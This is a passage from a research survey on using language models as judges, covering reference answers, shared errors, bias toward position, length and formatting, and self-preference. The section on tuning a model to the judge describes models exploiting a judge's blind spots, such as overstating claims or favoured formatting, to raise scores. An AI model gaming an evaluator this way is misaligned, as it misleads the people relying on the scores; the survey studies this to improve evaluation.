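| Phi 4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, and the fifth, Yi, did badly on both. Kappa depends partly on how many of the answers are correct, which differs between the two groups of questions. A second test removed this difference by pairing one correct answer with one incorrect answer in every comparison. In that test, GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. A human reference raised these to 0.92 and 0.83.

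A correct reference mattered more than a strong judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, could grade better with human references than GPT-4o did without them. Qwen's lowest kappa in the table with a human reference is 0.54, while GPT-4o's highest without one is 0.52, even counting the tests where it wrote its own reference.

### How a shared mistake passes

A judge without a reference answer has to work out or recall the answer itself and compare it with the one it is grading. If the judge and the model under test make the same mistake, their answers match and the judge accepts the wrong answer. If only the judge makes a mistake, it may reject a correct answer.

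The experiments with different references fit this explanation. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference before comparing two answers, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. When the researchers gave judges human references edited to contain an error, the judges rejected many correct answers. References from unrelated questions did not have this effect.

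The source of the reference mattered less. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given human references, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed, and 0.46 when they were given no reference. Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than writing one.

A judge can also fail on a question it can answer, as GPT-4 did with the price of the books. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 in 20 trials with mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted wrong mathematics in 14 of them with the ordinary instructions, in 6 when told to reason first, and in 3 when given a reference answer.

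GPT-4 had written those references. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that MT-Bench supplies for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Even with the best of the three methods, the judge could therefore be grading against a wrong answer.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Jev gave 92 wrong verdicts. In those cases, 55.8% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's error, when 27.5% would be expected if the mistakes were independent. The three models' combined verdict was never more accurate than the most accurate single judge.

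### How overall agreement hides the hard questions

In this invented example, a judge grades 500 answers without a reference answer, and experts grade the same answers. The judge could have correctly answered the questions behind 400 of them.

| Questions | Answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer | 400 | 80 | 8 | 96% | 0.88 |
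| Judge cannot answer | 100 | 60 | 42 | 52% | 0.13 |
| All | 500 | 140 | 50 | 87% | 0.66 |

The judge had an agreement rate of 87%, but on the hard questions it accepted 70% of the wrong answers and 85% of the correct ones (34 of 40). Its verdict on a hard question is therefore weak evidence of whether the answer is correct.

Suppose assistants A and B do equally well on the easy questions, but A gets 20 more of the hard ones right. A's true lead is 20 answers out of 500, or four percentage points. But the judge accepts only 20 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 3 more of A's answers, a lead of 0.6 points. The published lead of half a point could therefore reflect a much larger difference in ability, which readers could not detect from the total score. Anyone who validates a judge on a human-labelled sample should report agreement on the hard questions separately.

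### What reasoning models have changed

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. They took questions on academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming that a program could mark, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so the judge could learn little from their style.

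GPT-4o chose correctly in 56.6% of the pairs, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, did so in 80.9% at its highest setting. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if it contradicted itself. Tan and colleagues describe many strong models, including GPT-4o, as just slightly better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge guessing at random each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of the pairs.

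A judge can sometimes recognise a correct answer it could not have given, but it can also miss one it could have given. When four models also tried to solve the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Solving and judging scores differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems but judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, perhaps because a judge can spot a faulty step without being able to solve the whole problem. Claude solved 88.1% of the programming problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the pairs.

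*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that current models do much better on the same 350 pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning was right on 94.7% of them and GPT-5.6 on 93.1%. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%.

These figures are averages over the two orders, so a judge that contradicts itself on a pair gets half a point, where the 2024 rule gave it none. This explains only part of the improvement. Opus 5.5 gave the wrong verdict 5.3% of the time, so it erred on at most 10.6% of the pairs and would score at least 89.4% under the old rule, still well above o3-mini's 80.9%.

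Reasoning itself seems to account for much of the gain. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it, although the test with reasoning showed the answers in only one order. Reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, so a benchmark with thousands of answers might have to omit it.

A score near 95% does not mean that judges can now grade answers to any question. The wrong answers in JudgeBench are the mistakes of a 2024 model, and newer models may have seen the pairs in training because they have been public since then. When Tan and colleagues made new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A comparable test of Opus 5.5 would use questions that Opus 5.5 itself sometimes gets wrong. Reasoning has made such questions rarer, but the 2024 pairs don't measure how well Opus 5.5 grades answers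 to them.

### Generous verdicts without a reference

When a judge can't tell whether an answer is correct, it often accepts it. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, measured judges' knowledge of a task in three languages, then had them grade answers with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on a subset of the answers suggests that the changes were mostly right. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it doesn't show how often a typical judge's verdicts would change.

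*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern in 12 judge models that scored answers on a scale. The scores bunched near the top because most answers look strong when a judge sees them one at a time.

### Comparisons with experts

Dietitians and psychologists often have to decide whether advice is safe and suitable, which is harder to check than a number. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for each profession and collected two answers to each, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in pairs from their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

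| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-4 was not far above chance, but the experts were far from unanimous themselves. The study also reports agreement on separate qualities, such as accuracy, where agreement was 56% in dietetics and 80% in mental health. Each of those figures comes from only about ten requests, too few for a firm comparison.

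In the written explanations, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what disorder they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and mainly checked whether the answer had followed the request. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts preferred short answers that would not overwhelm a patient. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer judges may do better.

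*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for candidates to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then write a judgment on a case in two hours. The models took the exam under the same time limits after the human candidates had finished, and the official committee marked the models' papers. GPT-4.1 got 74% of the multiple-choice questions right and Bielik 70%. Claude ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right.

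None of the models passed the written part. GPT-4o also marked the judgments, using eight criteria from the committee's own documents, and its marks often differed from the committee's. Thirty of the 100 points are for using laws that exist, are necessary and apply to the case. An examiner who doesn't know which laws apply can't award those points correctly, however clear the criterion is. The study is a reason for caution about such judges, but it covers only three models and one written case, so it can't establish how often they fail.

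Legal grading can go much better when the answers are more clear-cut. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The raters had the official answer to every question and the relevant legal documents. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, in some cases because a correct answer was not specific enough.

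Experts don't always provide a single standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam essay 1, 7 and 8 points, while three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 point did so because it never cited the decisive section of the law. The model judges also identified the omission but treated the reasoning as acceptable. This is only one essay, but model judges also agreed more often than experts in *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning. Three models agreed with each other on 80% to 85% of the points they checked, a higher rate than between two human experts. The models may have applied the criteria more consistently than the experts, or they may have missed the same things.

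### What references, rubrics and tools can add

The evidence is strongest for giving judges reference answers to questions with one correct answer. *No Free Labels* found large gains with human references, and *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that models could use a reference to grade questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference for each prompt and gave the references to 14 inexpensive models of the same type as Jev. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. GPT-5.6 could probably solve most of the questions itself, so the method passes its knowledge to the other models and would not help with a question that GPT-5.6 gets wrong.

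Judges don't always use a reference properly. Lee (2026) replaced correct references with incorrect ones and found that judges became unreliable when the reference contradicted the answer they would have given. A judge may also be unreliable when a correct reference contradicts its own answer, for example because the law has recently changed. In a test of spoken questions in Telugu, *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, marked down correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

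A reference can also make judging worse when many different answers would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on news summaries. A reference summary alone did not help the judge find errors, and adding one to the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. The judge may treat any difference from the reference as a mistake. Subramanian's results on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, also suggest caution, because references lowered the scores of the four models that had done best without them.

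Expert rubrics suit longer answers because they list what a good answer must contain without fixing its wording. They help most when they include the relevant facts. For example, a judge can check whether an answer "cites Section 1023/1 and explains the good-faith exception" without having to work out which law applies, as it would with "cites the applicable law". Writing such a specific rubric takes an expert's time for every question, as writing a reference does, and the rubric may omit a good argument that the expert hadn't thought of.

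A judge that can run code can test some answers instead of relying on its opinion. This should help most with programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at solving problems than at choosing between two solutions. But tests can also be wrong. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, their automatic checks rejected some correct answers because of minor formatting differences, so they added a second check to remove those cases.

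Looking facts up can reveal errors that no judge could find in the answer alone. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. Across a larger set of answers, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 (0.5 is chance), while the weakest judge with the source reached 0.775.

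In those tests, the researchers supplied the right source. A judge that does its own search may find the wrong one, and Kumar and colleagues' judge raised many more false complaints when it was given a plausible but wrong document. Models also differ in how well they use search results. In the Polish examination, a simple search of the statutes raised GPT-4.1's score on the 50 multiple-choice questions from 72% to 84%, but the same passages lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's from 64% to 54%. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that relies on a search could make the same mistakes.

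None of these remedies provides a standard for a question nobody can answer yet. An expert can't write a reference for a forecast until the event happens, or for an open research problem until someone solves it, although a program can sometimes check a proposed proof. If experts disagree about the right treatment or legal strategy, a reference from one of them turns that person's opinion into the standard. Personal decisions are harder still, because the best choice depends on what the user wants and on facts that may not be in the prompt. If the tenant asks whether to sue her landlord, a judge can check whether the assistant gave the correct deadline and mentioned the court fees, but it has no standard for deciding whether suing is worth the trouble to her.

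## Which features other than quality change a judge's verdict?

The order of two answers, their length and their formatting can change a judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. In a 2026 comparison of five judges, formatting had the largest effect, preferences about length differed between judges, and most remedies helped only some of the judges. Judges also err by keeping their verdict after an edit that changes what the answer claims.

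### Changing one feature at a time

A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because longer answers may contain more useful information. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same and count how often the verdict changes. These changes reflect the effect of that feature plus random variation, which researchers can estimate by having the judge grade the same answer twice.

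In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges for position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question in MT-Bench twice, then asked judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases. The researchers attributed part of this to a preference for the label "Assistant A", because Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when they renamed the assistants in the prompt.

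To test the effect of length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five points became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Those judges are now of historical interest, but the study's remedy for position bias is still the usual one. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Choosing the order at random requires only one verdict per pair instead of two. A preference for the first answer then helps both assistants equally and cancels out when many verdicts are averaged, although many single verdicts will still be wrong. The judge grades the answers of assistants A and B one at a time, so position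 bias can't affect the grades, but length and formatting can.

### Formatting, length and position in later judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied the same method to five later models. Each test used pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie, and the bias score was

*b* = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

A score of 0 means no net preference, and a score of 1 means the judge always picks the answer with the feature. The style pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The length pairs compared an answer with a version that a model had expanded to about 2.8 times the length, under instructions to add no new facts.

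| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so judges might be right to prefer it. To check, two people compared 30 of the style pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers in general prefer, but readability alone doesn't easily explain a gap of up to 40 percentage points.

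The length scores are less certain because each comes from 50 pairs. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are too large to be explained by chance. Soumik also paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that only counted words would also prefer the complete answers, so this result is most informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour the padded answers.

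Judges can differ from people in how they respond to length and citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions on which researchers had voted. They used a regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding the other measured features constant. Length made no significant difference to the human votes, but the judges Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. People preferred answers with fewer citations, and Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge, had the same preference more strongly. An increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork and by 3.5 with people.

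Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges and concluded that the problem was now negligible. But that test used pairs of identical answers, and Zheng and colleagues had already found that the 2023 judges always declared identical answers a tie, so Claude-v1 would have passed Soumik's test too. A judge can also score near zero even if swapping the answers often changes its verdict, as long as it favours the first and second places equally often. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat gave contradictory verdicts on 43.6% of close pairs, which suggests that order still matters when answers are similar but not identical.

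Early findings about judge bias therefore need more correction on formatting and length than on position. Early work paid little attention to formatting, which had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. Nobody can assume that a judge favors long answers without testing that judge.

### How much the remedies helped

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline, and the table shows five. In "both orders", the judge sees the answers in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as ties. In "rubric", the judge scores five criteria. In "reasoning", it analyses the answers step by step before deciding. "Combined" uses the rubric and the reasoning in both orders.

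The first number in each cell is the percentage agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
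| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |

The combined method gave Gemini Flash the highest agreement on MT-Bench, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict, but it lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 13 points. Reasoning was the safest choice because it didn't lower agreement for any judge on either set. Of the 20 changes on MT-Bench, only three remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These were Claude's changes with reasoning and with the combined method, and Flash's change with the combined method.

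Using both orders lowered agreement on LLMBar for every judge, but the drop may be due more to the scoring than to the remedy. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie counts as wrong. When a judge sees a pair in only one order, a verdict that depends on the order is still right about half of the time by luck. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points therefore suggests that order decided about 22% of its verdicts, assuming the better answer came first as often as second. Soumik attributes the drop to ties replacing correct verdicts in clear-cut cases. But these ties arise only when a judge's verdict changes with the order, so a judge with almost no bias towards one position can still be sensitive to order.

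The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's style bias to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No remedy reduced length bias in every judge.

Telling a judge to ignore a feature may have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to counter length bias, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. For formatting, Soumik suggests either giving a similar instruction or converting all answers to one format before judging. Converting the answers is more reliable, but it also removes formatting that helps the user, such as a table of prices.

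### Correcting the win rate for length

Another approach leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the score afterwards. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled version, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a regression to the verdicts. For model *m*, baseline *b* and prompt *x*, it estimates

P(*m* wins on *x*) = logistic[(θ*ₘ* − θ*_b*) + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ*ₘ* − ψ*_b*) · γ*ₓ*].

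The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, which limits the adjustment for length. The third term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other.

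After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt and average the results. This average estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and one of its answers is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives a 65% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance would be 50%.

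The correction assumes that whatever goes together with length is not quality, which is often wrong. In the example of the tenant's deposit, a longer answer might win because it adds that she has to supply her new address in writing. If a model's longer answers often win for reasons like this, the regression includes their advantage in φ, and setting the length term to zero removes it. If a model's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons at equal length, and the corrected win rate depends on the shape of the formula. Since the regression corrects only for length, a preference for markdown stays in the score.

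Balancing the test set instead can also go wrong. RewardBench tests judges and reward models, which score answers during training, on pairs with a known better answer. According to Chen and colleagues, its length control was meant to keep the better answer no longer than the worse one, so that judges would gain nothing by preferring longer answers. In the released pairs, the better answer is longer only 40.3% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer is therefore right on 59.7% of pairs, so the control reversed the confound and gave an advantage to judges that prefer short answers.

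RM-Bench, a similar test set, deliberately varies style by giving every answer in three versions. A simple program that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, correctly predicted 54.7% of RM-Bench's labels, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same kind of program correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. People may prefer certain surface features, or better answers may tend to have them, and we can't tell which from the votes. So when a remedy raises a judge's agreement with MT-Bench votes, the judge may have become better at recognising quality, or may only have moved closer to the voters' taste in style.

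### Edits that should change the verdict

Tests of position, length and style check only whether a verdict stays the same when it should. In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues also tested whether verdicts change when they should. The judges scored 0.945 for stability and 0.319 for responsiveness.

The researchers made two kinds of minimal edits. Some changed the meaning, either by broadening a claim (such as changing "some" to "all") or by making it more forceful (such as deleting "may"). Others changed only the register, clause order or format.

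One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended aspect had changed. The judges came from a third group of model families. Three people, who didn't know which sentence in each pair had been edited, then labelled all 478 pairs by whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. A model doing this labelling might have overlooked the same changes as the judges. The three people agreed with each other 85% of the time, and the researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

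Judges changed their verdicts in 38% of cases when an edit widened a claim and in 26% when it made the claim more forceful. They did so for only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often, on 56% of all the edits that altered the meaning, and Llama 4 Scout least often, on 9%.

The stability figure needs more caution because high stability was partly a condition of the test. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Without this requirement, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would get a perfect score for responsiveness. The main finding is therefore how few meaningful changes the judges detected under this requirement.

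The 0.945 also doesn't cover length, because the researchers excluded both kinds of edit they had planned for lengthening a sentence. The annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits kept the meaning the same. At first, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In about two thirds of a batch of 46, most annotators thought the padding changed how much the sentence claimed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but one annotator still objected when an edit described something more precisely. A model also expanded Soumik's length pairs, which may contain similar changes in meaning, and these changes may explain some of the preference for longer answers.

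### Tuning a model to the judge

A judge's weaknesses matter more once developers use its scores to improve a model. Chen and colleagues argue that a model may exploit whatever the judge can't distinguish, although they did not test this. If leaving out a needed "may" rarely lowers the score, the model can overstate its claims with almost no penalty, and if a confident tone raises the score, overstating can earn a higher one.

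A simple model shows how this affects the score. Write the judge's score as *s* = *q* + *t*, where *q* is the quality of the answers and *t* is what the judge adds for features it happens to like. A developer tries many versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. If *q* and *t* vary independently and follow normal distributions, the share of the gain that comes from quality is on average

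Var(*q*) / [Var(*q*) + Var(*t*)].

If *q* and *t* vary equally, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. But adding headings to an answer is easier than making it more accurate, so the versions may differ more in *t*. If the standard deviation of *t* is twice that of *q*, the share falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A version that scores 10 points above average would then be only 2 points above average in quality.

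Tuning a model to a judge also weakens the judge's score as evidence of quality. Among models not tuned to a judge, clear structure and a confident tone may go together with accuracy, so a judge that rewards them can still rank the models fairly well. When developers train for these features directly, a model can have both without being accurate. In the extreme case, answers with no useful content have won automatic benchmarks.

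Developers can unintentionally tune a model to a judge, for instance by checking every new version on the same public benchmark and releasing the one that scores best. If the makers of assistant A did this and the makers of B did not, A's half-point lead may come from that selection. Grading both assistants with a judge that neither company used would be fairer, but only to the extent that the new judge's biases differ from the original's. Four of the five judges in Soumik's study clearly favored markdown.

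### What Google's audit would catch

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a report on the news site IT Brief, describes three parts of the guidance: grading the same output repeatedly, comparing model judges with human experts, and using several judges.

Repeated grading detects random inconsistency, which Google takes as a sign that the rubric may be too ambiguous. It doesn't detect a steady preference for long or formatted answers, and it detects position bias only if the testers also swap the answers. Choosing the judge that repeats its grades most often can also mean choosing the worse judge. In Chen and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout repeated its grade 97% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41%, although Haiku was far more responsive to changes in meaning. Haiku's grades allowed more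 distinct cut-offs, and exact repeats are less likely on a finer scale.

Google recommends using measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, to compare the judge with experts. This comparison should expose a lenient judge if the sample contains enough bad answers. A style bias that the experts don't share would also lower the agreement, but readers could not identify the cause from the score alone. If the experts share the bias, the comparison won't detect it.

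Google suggests two ways to use several judges. In the first, each judge grades only one criterion, so that neat formatting is less likely to raise the mark for accuracy. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) gives some reason to separate the criteria. It reports that many widely used judges don't follow the grading scheme they are given, measured by how well their overall verdicts follow from their marks on the separate criteria. But a confident tone may still sway a judge that grades only accuracy.

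In the second version, at least two different models grade the same output, and the testers look for disagreement. This could reveal a length bias, since Llama and Claude differ on length, and may help show whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. It would often miss a preference for markdown, because most judges share it. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Their task was to decide how one sentence relates to another, so the number may differ for chat answers.

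As Lagonsin describes them, none of the three parts tests whether a judge notices a change in meaning. A team could test this by changing one fact in each answer the judge accepted, so that the answer becomes wrong, and counting how many the judge now rejects. It could also remove the formatting from all 1,000 answers by assistants A and B and have the judge grade them again. If formatting raises the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points, and A formats 60% of its answers while B formats 40%, formatting alone would put A ahead by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, slightly more than its published lead.

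## Do judges favour their own answers and those of related models?

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may have written the best answers. The first studies didn't establish which. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that judges favour their own answers.

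Studies with better controls attribute much of the apparent self-preference to other causes. The remaining bias varies greatly between judges, and some mark their own answers down. Judges also tend to favour models from their own family, and a panel of judges from different companies only partly solves the problem.

### Comparing the judge with a gold judgement

One way to separate bias from quality is to ask how often the judge's answers deserve to win. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + *b*). Here δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers, *b* is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is the logistic function. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

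DBG = mean of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)].

Nobody can observe δ, so the researchers estimated the second term with a "gold judgement", the combined verdict of three models that had not written any of the answers.

Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge, but 54.5% under the gold judgement. They won 50.0% when Llama was the judge, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would make Qwen look mildly biased towards its own answers.

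Small models had much higher scores. When each model's answers competed with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Chen and colleagues sensibly recommend larger models as judges for this reason, but the score of 41.7 need not mean that the small model favours its own answers. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points without any self-preference.

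The gold judgement can also be wrong. On 100 pairs of answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. If the three gold models share some of a judge's bias, the subtraction removes that part too and underestimates the judge's bias.

### Comparing the judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

The coin-flipping problem calls for a different comparison. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at prompts where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for that answer over a better one. They then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the better one, and measured again. For each prompt,

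Δ = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer).

If the judge can't distinguish good answers from bad ones on a hard question, both probabilities are high and Δ is near zero. Only a preference for its own answer makes Δ positive. The researchers call this control the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

They applied it to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Qwen2.5-0.5B, tested on the data from *Beyond the Surface*, voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 49.8%, but Δ was −0.2 points, so it was choosing roughly at random.

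Some results differ greatly from the average. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a difference of 23 points in its own favour. On a set of mathematics problems, the same model was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for others'. The average reduction in mathematics was 98.8%, partly because a judge with a negative Δ counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics by 20 points, though on only 20 problems.

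These results fit the earlier evidence that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if the judge would have made the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own, and got consistent results. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not prevent such errors.

### Removing the text altogether

Both of these methods leave the judge with text in its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed a task without such text. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Although the wording was the same for every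 model, the choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by guessing.

On average, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. To separate these gaps from quality, the researchers fitted a regression:

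score = β₀ + β_S × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection.

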